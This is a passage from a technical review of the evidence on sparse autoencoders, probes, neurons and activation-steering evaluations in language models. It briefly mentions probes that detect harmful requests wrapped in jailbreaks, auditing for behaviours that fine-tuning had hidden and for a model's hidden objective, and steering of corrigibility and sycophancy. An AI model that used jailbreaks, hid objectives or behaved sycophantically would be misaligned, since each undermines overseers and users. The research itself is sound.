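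Features closer to the cutoff were more likely to stop firing on the paraphrase. Of the closest features, 94% stopped firing, compared with 0.6% of the farthest.

This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity with more active features. But their averages cover features of all frequencies above the minimum, and their main results come from JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own threshold and does not compete with others to be active. Their dictionaries were also up to 80 times larger than the largest GPT-2 dictionary, so the effect of size may only appear at a scale that Huang and colleagues did not test on GPT-2.

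As a repair, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training objective. It penalises the SAE when a feature that fires on a text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the features just below the cutoff. These are the results for rare features:

| Model and test texts | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the repair | 0.585 | 0.707 |
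| GPT-2, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

The repair hardly affected reconstruction. On new texts in GPT-2, however, rare features still failed to fire for 44% of paraphrases, and in Gemma the repair did not help. A simpler attempt to widen the gap at the cutoff lowered sensitivity to 0.428 and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

The absolute numbers need some caution because the researchers averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which had learned to reconstruct single-token activations. Some features may also respond to a particular wording, in which case they should stop firing on a paraphrase. "Rare" here means firing on 0.5% to 5% of activations, far more often than a feature for a London borough would. The study excluded rarer features from these averages because it had too little data on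 them.

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an SAE recovered the language model's own units, the seed should have little effect on which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

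They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE. Classic ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, even with the same number of active features. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations but doesn't give a complete or universal list of what the model uses.

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On many standard tests, including reconstruction and classifying a concept with a single feature, the SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference or did better.

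They then matched the features of each smaller SAE one-to-one with those of the reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature had a consistent counterpart if both methods gave the same match. It was a close match if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens:

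| Type of SAE | Training activations | Consistent counterpart | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Good test scores therefore do not mean that an SAE has found the same features as another SAE. A consistent counterpart in another run is also weak evidence that two features represent the same concept. In one such pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

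Whether 29% is a poor result depends on how many features two SAEs would share if both were trained on all 500 million activations from different seeds. If they shared only about 30%, as in the Llama example, the run with 50 million would already be close to the limit. However, two of the paper's three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, fully independent runs could agree less than the runs in the table.

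### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (November 2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important SAE features can be the least stable across training seeds. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the language model predicted text when they set the feature to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

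The cause is that, in many language models, some entries of the activation are enormous at a few tokens, often the first in a text. As a result, a single direction v accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the ten models tested. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways, such as with one feature along v, or with two features along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, where u is any direction at right angles to v. When both fire equally, the u parts cancel and only v remains. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they fire, so it allows any of these solutions, and each seed leads to a different one.

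This also explains why the features look important. Removing one feature of the pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's u part, which then disrupts the model's predictions. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, the parts outside v accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage.

The same direction distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If w is the share of the variance along v, the total unexplained share is

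U = w·U_v + (1 − w)·U_rest

where U_v and U_rest are the unexplained shares along v and in all other directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 1 − w was only about 0.0011, and the SAE rebuilt v almost perfectly. It left 33% of the rest unexplained, but this added only 0.33 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0004 to the total. The SAE therefore appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan tested three repairs:

- Removing v before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features that reappeared with another seed from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. It also reduced the error in the other directions, by 34% in Qwen and by up to 5% elsewhere.
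- Leaving features that partly point along v out of the importance ranking raised the share to 77.5–96% without any retraining.
- Adding a penalty on the sum of the feature values raised it from 6% to 95% in GPT-2, with almost no loss of reconstruction.

Classic ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty. In all eight models where the researchers compared SAE types, 95% to 100% of the top features of these SAEs reappeared. The problem was also small in the two Gemma 2 models, and the standard reconstruction measure was only slightly misleading for the Gemma Scope SAEs that much of the research above relies on.

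The dictionary as a whole remained unstable after the removal of v, with only 44% to 68% of all features reappearing with another seed, much as before. These SAEs were trained on only 5 million activations, so more data might have raised the share. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) partly explain the remaining instability by finding that the features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small groups of directions that do reappear. A finding about such a group could then replicate in a second dictionary even if the individual features do not reappear.

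## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools and random controls?

An SAE that misses concepts and has unreliable features could still be the best tool available. Researchers have tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and with SAEs whose parts they fixed at random values. In AxBench, single SAE features did poorly at detection and steering, although later work partly rebutted the steering result. A probe that combines several features might do better.

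### SAE features as inputs to a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran the main tests on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the most important ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

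An ordinary probe uses the activation at the last token. For an SAE probe, the researchers passed this activation through the SAE's encoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They hoped a probe trained on a few meaningful features would overfit less than one trained on thousands of raw activation values.

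To measure what SAEs add, the researchers started with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and evaluated it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as additional options and compared the test results.

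Adding a new tool can make the result worse under this rule. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researchers would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test result would fall from 0.89 to 0.87. If they had picked the method by its test score, adding a tool could never have lowered the result.

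With plenty of balanced data, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in four harder conditions:

- Little data: they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: positives made up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
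- Distribution shift: they changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

With little data or imbalanced classes, SAE probes made no meaningful difference to average performance at any setting tested. In the other two conditions, the validation data do not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often generalised worse to changed texts.

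The researchers used the layer where ordinary probes worked best, which favoured the probes. But they also gave the SAEs an advantage by choosing the SAE settings with the best average results on the test data. The SAEs still added nothing, so the negative result is fairly convincing for this kind of task.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team described these results as "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post. It also wrote that promising SAE results had repeatedly disappeared once it looked hard for a strong baseline.

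### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth and reported a similar failure. Two of them had also worked on the study of 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent. DeepMind's team had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, which makes its negative findings more credible.

The task was to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusal. The 4,046 training examples came from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones. The researchers added four kinds of jailbreak to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful texts into innocuous requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 final test examples came from other datasets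 and included new jailbreaks and new innocuous instructions, such as repeating a text in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new distributions. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new distributions. The team had expected them to do better there, because a probe with few inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

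Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. The researchers trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. With the public SAEs, this reduced performance by only 0.002 on test data like the training data, but by 0.048 on the new distributions. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the share of pairs of positive and negative examples that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. A poor choice of features cannot explain this loss, because the probe was trained on the full reconstruction.

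The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, and it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. Its reasons included the probing result, negative results from other groups, and known defects such as absorption.

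*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and now does more work with near-term uses in safety, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so the change is not in itself evidence against SAEs.

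### Discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a comment on DeepMind's post that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He considered this a question about classification more than about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, he objected, so the experiments do not test whether SAEs represent concepts well.

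He thought a fairer test would have people read the features' descriptions and decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar with a language model instead of people. They took eight-feature SAE probes that had done poorly on changed texts and had the language model rank each probe's features by relevance. In a dataset about the phrase "living room", it ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on changed texts by 0.024 in this dataset and by 0.052 in another. In a third, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The method may therefore help, but three datasets are too few to tell how often.

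A member of DeepMind's team replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so the large gap still counts against SAEs. But the same person thought most of the impressive applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe for it, and an SAE can hardly improve on that probe. But an SAE can still suggest what to look for when someone has no concept in mind and so nothing to label. Low coverage also matters less in discovery, because a tool that finds some unexpected patterns is useful even if it misses others. Because of those gaps, though, finding nothing suspicious among an SAE's features is weak evidence that nothing is there.

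In DeepMind's own project, an SAE helped researchers discover a flaw in their data. One of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and they removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes. Smith and colleagues point out that the cleaning also helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Comparing the SAE with the ordinary probe therefore understates how useful the SAE was to the project.

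Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find problems in datasets, including many wrong labels in a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But they got similar results by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages. So there is good evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected patterns, but much weaker evidence that they do so better than simpler tools. Similarly, Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective.

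Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He saw more value in controlling a known concept for which nobody has suitable data. His example was a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A person can find and remove SAE features related to gender without labelled data that separate gender from profession. This worked, but later research found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than expected, but still thought the approach could help where no simple fix exists.

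### SAEs with random parts

If SAEs rarely win on practical tasks, their scores on standard benchmarks need another explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual. A score that measures what an SAE has learned should fall sharply when much of the learning is impossible. They tried three versions:

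- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random initial direction, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training can change only its threshold and its direction.

They used four standard measures. The first is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how accurately the best single feature classifies a labelled concept, and chance is again 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can alter one fact,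 such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

These are results for Gemma 2 2B. The first row is for a JumpReLU SAE and the others are for a BatchTopK SAE:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | — | — |
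| Sparse probing | 0.70 | — | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The most damaging result is for sparse probing, where an SAE with random directions did as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this happens because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The test uses labelled data to pick the best feature, so a large dictionary has an advantage even if it has learned little from training.

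The evidence against the other measures is weaker than it first appears. The paper's abstract reports that the random versions matched trained SAEs on causal editing, 0.73 to 0.72. Since the frozen versions scored at most 0.63, the 0.73 must come from the soft-frozen decoder, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction d that meets its limit can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random initial direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore a partly trained SAE more than a random one.

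The causal editing score also has a high floor. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. An SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.07 to 0.12 above this floor, and a trained SAE scores 0.22 to 0.24 above it. The score distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones, although less clearly than one would like.

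Korznikov and colleagues tried the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that features stay close to their random starting directions during ordinary training, even after the reconstruction error has mostly stopped falling. If so, this would help explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features.

The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That is a fair reading of the tests on real models, but much of the case for SAEs depends on these measures, so a flaw in them also weakens that case.

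Their other experiment is direct evidence against some SAEs. They created 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, then trained four types of SAE with the correct numbers of total and active features. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only 3), yet they explained about 67% of the variance.

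In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones, just as the concepts that had features in Claude 3 Sonnet tended to be common. TopK's lead may not carry over to real models, because the artificial data lacked the massive activations that make TopK features unstable.

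### New combinations of known factors

When SAE probes fail on new data, the cause may be a decoder that contains the wrong directions or an encoder that picks the wrong features from a good set. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

Each artificial activation is a sum of a few active factors, and there are more factors than dimensions. Some factors never occur together during training. For example, the training data might pair factor 1 with factor 2 and factor 2 with factor 3, while the test data pair factor 1 with factor 3. A probe for factor 1 could do well in training by treating factor 3 as a sign that factor 1 is absent, but this shortcut would fail on the new pair.

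As an alternative to an encoder, the researchers used an algorithm called FISTA. For each activation h, it searches for the feature values f that minimise

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where the columns of W are the directions in the dictionary. It starts afresh on every input, so it cannot learn which factors usually occur together.

A FISTA-based classifier given the true directions in W was about 97% accurate on new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 factors, so the problem is solvable. When the researchers learned the directions through FISTA, accuracy reached 92% for up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

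In the decisive test, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained SAE's directions and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. This hardly helped, so they blame the learned directions. Their own alternative also learned inaccurate directions at a larger scale. With 5,000 factors, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to fail. If k of n concepts are active at a time, a method like FISTA needs roughly

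d ≥ C·k·ln(n/k)

dimensions to recover them. In the experiments, C was about 2. With a million concepts and 100 active, that gives about 1,840 dimensions. Reading all of the concepts with linear probes would take about 20,000, though this estimate leaves out an unknown constant. Many language models have about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the first method but not the second.

By the same formula, the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues would need about 200 dimensions (2 × 20 × ln 160 ≈ 203), but it had only 100. Some of the SAEs' poor results may therefore reflect an unusually hard problem. However, the TopK SAE still learned the directions when all of them were equally common.

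It is unclear how far the argument applies to real language models. The estimate of 20,000 dimensions is for reading every concept, and a single important concept could still be easy to read. For example, DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect on new jailbreaks, which also combine a known concept with something unfamiliar.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations, but only with test texts similar to the training texts, because no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts. Across eight datasets in Gemma 2 2B, their method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The three methods ranked in the same order on artificial data, but a 0.2-point lead over an ordinary probe would rarely justify running a search for every input.

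### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Language models already contain a kind of dictionary. Between its attention steps, a model has feedforward layers made of neurons, and each neuron has a fixed output vector w. When a neuron has the activation value a, it changes the running total to

h′ = h + a·w

This has the same form as ordinary steering, except that the strength depends on the context. It needs no separate training, so everyone who studies the same model gets the same neurons, and differences between random seeds are not a problem.

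*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested trained dictionaries on a transformer built so that only a few neurons are active at a time, which means the neurons' output vectors can serve as the true directions. It compared an SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output. The transcoder's directions were on average 53% closer to the true ones, measured by cosine similarity, and its error was 3.8 times lower. Some of the SAE's failure to find the right directions therefore comes from its training target and does not apply to every sparse dictionary.

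A transcoder may reproduce neurons the model already has. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons in a layer and treats the result as a small transcoder. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often fires on unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead examined what neurons add to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of a Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire,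 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also concluded that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the texts that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

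The detection result is consistent with DeepMind's finding that a labelled probe is hard to beat when the concept is known. It covers only harmful text, so it provides little evidence about how many other concepts have a suitable neuron. Picking neurons by the texts that activate them has the same limitation as labelling SAE features that way.

Neurons may also be competitive with SAEs for discovery. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. An SAE would need to do better than that to be worth training.

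## What kinds of evaluation exposed the overclaims?

Researchers found most of the failures so far by changing one thing that the original experiment had kept fixed. Each change tests a different sense of "general", so a method can pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What changes | Claim it can refute | Earlier finding | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for each input | Only the reporting, which no longer averages over inputs | The method works on every input | Steering vectors moved about a third of inputs backwards | Almost nothing, given saved results |
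| Fixed list of many concepts | The concept | The recipe is concept-agnostic | Labelled SAE features covered at most 17% of the concepts in AxBench | 70,000 steered answers per method and layer in AxBench |
| New models | The language model | The recipe works in any model | Of ten models, only Llama 1 clearly improved on both tests of DoLa | The whole experiment again for each model, including the search for a layer and strength |
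| Strong simple baselines | The method, on the same data | The good results are due to the new method | SAE probes added nothing to ordinary probes across 113 datasets | One prompt or linear probe per concept |
| Random controls | The direction, or the SAE's weights | The method found something that the model represents | An SAE with random directions matched a trained one at sparse probing | Dozens of extra runs per setting, or another SAE |
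| Data that reverse a confounder | The link between concept and confounder | The probe or vector still works in new settings | In Llama, eight of nine truth probes scored below chance when the false answer obeyed the instructions | Little computing, but new data that someone has to check |

Tests that take little work have exposed about as much as tests that take a lot. Tan and colleagues found the inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect by looking at the slope for each input. Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of results from one ordinary linear probe.

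The compute-heavy tests also leave gaps, because researchers who vary one factor widely usually vary the others little. AxBench tests 500 concepts on only two models, while Da Silva and colleagues tested up to 36 models on only 11 tasks. Running AxBench's steering test on 36 models would take about 2.5 million steered answers per method, even with one layer per model.

Random controls can also support a claim. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) re-tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on its seven original behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the CAA vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did. CAA moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction,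 while the effects of all three controls stayed close to zero, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

Benchmarks also need controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scrambled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature had the wrong direction, and ran six common benchmarks on it. Three of them, including sparse probing and automatic interpretability, gave almost the same score as for the intact SAE. These three measure only when features fire, so a high score on them is not evidence that the directions are useful for steering.

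Reversing a confounder can expose overclaims about steering as well as about probes. If a vector seems to repair a model's logical reasoning but only makes the answer "invalid" more likely, it will correct mistakes on invalid arguments and cause new ones on valid arguments. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) therefore tested such repairs on rules that the models could already apply, and found that the repairs often reflected a general bias towards one label.

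### Multiple-choice scores and free text

Much of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions, where the effect is easy to measure, but people mostly want to steer free text. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) showed that multiple-choice and free-text results can disagree.

They used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, despite a system prompt instructing the model never to let users change it. They then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed a "yes" and a "no" option, the steered model chose yes. When they removed the options and kept the same steering, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The test used one question and one randomly sampled answer per format, so it shows that the two formats can give different results,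 but not how often they do.

Reading only the generated text can also make steering look less effective than it was. A model steered towards myopia still wrote that it would wait for a better car. But when the decisive word was sampled, "latter", which means waiting, had a probability of 0.39, while "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.55.

Pres and colleagues proposed that evaluations use realistic contexts, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline. In their version, GPT-4 writes two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one with the behaviour and one without. The researchers then measure how steering changes the log-likelihood of each, focusing on cases where the unsteered model favours the behaviour least.

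They tested CAA and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method that shifts selected attention heads along a direction linked to truthful answers. On the hardest quarter of cases, ITI raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. CAA for corrigibility lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of unwanted continuations by 0.04, but also lowered that of corrigible ones by 0.01. For myopia, the corresponding drops were 0.05 and 0.02.

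Pres and colleagues concluded that CAA works less well than previously reported. That seems fair for promoting a behaviour, although unwanted continuations lost more likelihood than wanted ones, so the model's relative preference still moved in the intended direction. As the researchers acknowledge, text written by GPT-4 may be unlike anything Llama would write, so their method only approximates a test of free text.

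Larger tests have since evaluated the answers that steered models write. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the published CAA vectors to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three language models rated 918 answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings on a sample of 180. The hallucination vector worked in both multiple-choice answers and free text. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on free text (−0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but clearly increased sycophancy in free text, by 1.11 points.

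The refusal and sycophancy results agree with those in the original CAA paper. They also show that multiple-choice tests can miss a success as well as exaggerate one.

Raj had a language model rate free text from four models on a scale from 0 to 4, with 24 prompts per behaviour. Average sycophancy was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when he subtracted the vector, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when he added it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he added or subtracted the vector. A vector can therefore steer multiple-choice answers in both directions but free text in only one.

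### Steering towards a letter

Gao and colleagues also found a reason for such disagreements. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant.

A vector that should move the model from "taboo" to "expected" can be tested on a new question in which A means expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector should make A more likely if it carries the meaning, but C more likely if it carries the letter that stood for "expected" in the original questions.

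With the original letters, steering raised the target's log-likelihood relative to the alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. Under the five other assignments, the effect on the original letters was still 3.00 to 4.13. The effect on the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and in two of the five assignments steering moved the model away from the intended meaning.

Gao and colleagues identified the directions that most affect the model's choice between letters and split the vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along those directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. When they built the vector from activations recorded before the answer options appeared, the effect almost vanished.

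The researchers used one fixed assignment of letters for each vector, a practice Wehner and colleagues warn against. Vectors from randomised questions should therefore have less of this problem. The result also varied. In a larger test that changed the order and type of labels too, Qwen 2.5 followed the meaning more than the letter, and so did the models on average on another dataset about social norms.

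Multiple-choice tests may still be adequate for comparing methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the difference in means was the best method on most datasets in both multiple-choice and free-text tests. A ranking of methods can carry over to free text even if results for particular behaviours do not.

Evaluating free text requires a judge, which adds a source of error. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour. For example, a judge scoring hallucination may give incoherent text a high score.

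### Side effects and new languages

AxBench lowers a method's score if the steered answer is irrelevant or badly written, but it does not test whether steering damages other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite that does. It compares 23 methods on 500 concepts from the same source as AxBench's, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. The same language model wrote the training examples with and without each concept, so differences between writers do not complicate the results as they did in AxBench.

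The suite has 15 measures. One rates how clearly the concept appears in the answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and needless refusals. The other three cover transfer to new languages and dependence on the training data. For each side effect j, the researchers compute the loss relative to the unsteered model as a share of the measure's range:

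dⱼ = (unsteered score − steered score) / range

They reverse the sign where a lower score is better and average the eleven values. An average of 0.10 means the measures got worse by a tenth of their range on average.

No activation steering method put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without causing more side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which had scored higher than prompting on AxBench, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 at those settings. More generally, stronger steering brought larger side effects.

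An average over eleven measures depends on their weights, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of cases, no other method beat prompting on both the concept rating and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore reach a different conclusion. Some steering methods can also reach a higher concept rating than prompting if the user accepts worse side effects, so prompting isn't the best choice for everyone.

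For the language test, the researchers chose a strength for each method on English instructions and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They then divided each method's average improvement in AxBench score across the four new languages by its improvement in English. In the smaller model, prompting kept all of its improvement (a ratio of 1.00). The ratio was 0.92 for Heyman and Vandeputte's method, 0.66 for ReFT-r1, 0.57 for HyperSteer and 0.46 for the difference in means.

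These losses came mostly from lower relevance and fluency rather than from the concept disappearing. With the difference in means, the concept rating rose by 0.31 in both English and the other languages, so a test that measured only the concept would have found perfect transfer. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

Yang and colleagues tested every single-layer method at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. They chose this layer because HyperSteer and two other methods were designed for it, so methods that work better elsewhere may have scored too low. They also chose steering strengths on the same English prompts they used for scoring, which favors methods with many strengths to choose from. Prompting had no strength to tune, so this can't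 explain its good result.

The suite takes a lot of compute to run. For one method at one strength, the side-effect tests use about 47,000 prompts, of which 9,000 need a written answer. Testing that method at 14 strengths takes about 658,000 prompts per model.

Raj tested side effects on a smaller scale. He chose the strongest setting whose measured loss on three standard benchmarks stayed within a limit, then tested the chosen settings unchanged on new questions. The average steering effect barely changed, from 0.125 on the first set to 0.124 on the second, but the limit on losses held less reliably. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings still had both a clear effect and an acceptable loss, though sampling noise may account for some of the failures. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did.

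Even these results apply only to the benchmarks he protected. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 10 points on average. He used only 64 problems per model, so most of the individual drops were not statistically significant. Still, the average drop suggests that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to longer reasoning.

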